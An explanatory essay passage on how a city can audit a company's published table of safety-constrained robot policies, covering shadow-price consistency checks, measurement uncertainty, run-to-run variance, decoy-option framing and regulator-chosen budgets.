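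A company's table of shadow prices can be checked without new measurements. Ding and colleagues prove that the best reward is a concave function of the budget, so the shadow price cannot rise as the budget loosens. If the table showed prices of 500, 67 and then 90 as the budget loosened, either a mixture of policies would beat one of the published ones or the measurements would be wrong. A table can pass this check and still be far from the best achievable results.

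Shadow prices are also hardest to measure where contacts are rare. Suppose the company tests each policy on 2,000 trips and observes the expected 2 contacts for Slow, 10 for Steady, 40 for Fast and 200 for Reckless. Even if it knows the rewards exactly, the 95% range for the shadow price between Slow and Steady is about 270 to 3,300 points per contact, while the range between Fast and Reckless is only about 5 to 8. Estimating the price between Slow and Steady to within about 20% would take around 36,000 trips with each policy.

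Results also vary from one training run to the next. Tomilin and colleagues' 95% intervals extended about 90% either side of the average result with two runs and 22% with five. On two tasks, the results of three runs happened to be so close that the interval was narrower than with 20 runs. A company should therefore publish ranges and the number of runs used to calculate them.

If software has learned the cost function from people's comparisons, the contact column may also be wrong. Li and colleagues point out that standard methods for learning from comparisons tend to miss the long tail of very bad episodes, so they underestimate the average cost. Every policy would then look safer than it is.

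### Who chooses the options

People often choose the middle option. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky reported that people offered two cameras, at about $170 and $240, split evenly between them. When the researchers added a third at $470, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% the cheapest.

Regulators may be more careful than camera buyers, but a company that wanted to run Fast could still show the city only Steady, Fast and Reckless. A company that wanted to run Steady could show Slow, Steady and Fast. Every number in both tables would be correct. The scale of a graph can also hide differences between policies. If the axis runs evenly from 0 to 100 contacts per 1,000 trips, Slow and Steady nearly overlap, although Steady hits five times as many people as Slow.

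The city can prevent most of this by choosing the budgets itself before the company trains anything. It could set budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 contacts per 1,000 trips and require the company to report every result, including failures. An independent laboratory could then try to beat a few of those results. This is practical in a shared simulator, but harder if the company won't release its software.

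The price column may cause more trouble than the rest of the table. Officials who choose Fast would be turning down a chance to save lives at $6.7 million each. This is a taboo trade-off, and they might avoid it by delaying the decision or letting the company make it. Removing the column wouldn't help much, because a journalist could calculate the price from the other columns. The city could instead describe the trade-off in terms of what people would lose, such as the extra minutes patients would wait for medicine. It could also agree on a maximum contact rate before seeing any prices, then use the frontier only to decide how far below that maximum to go.
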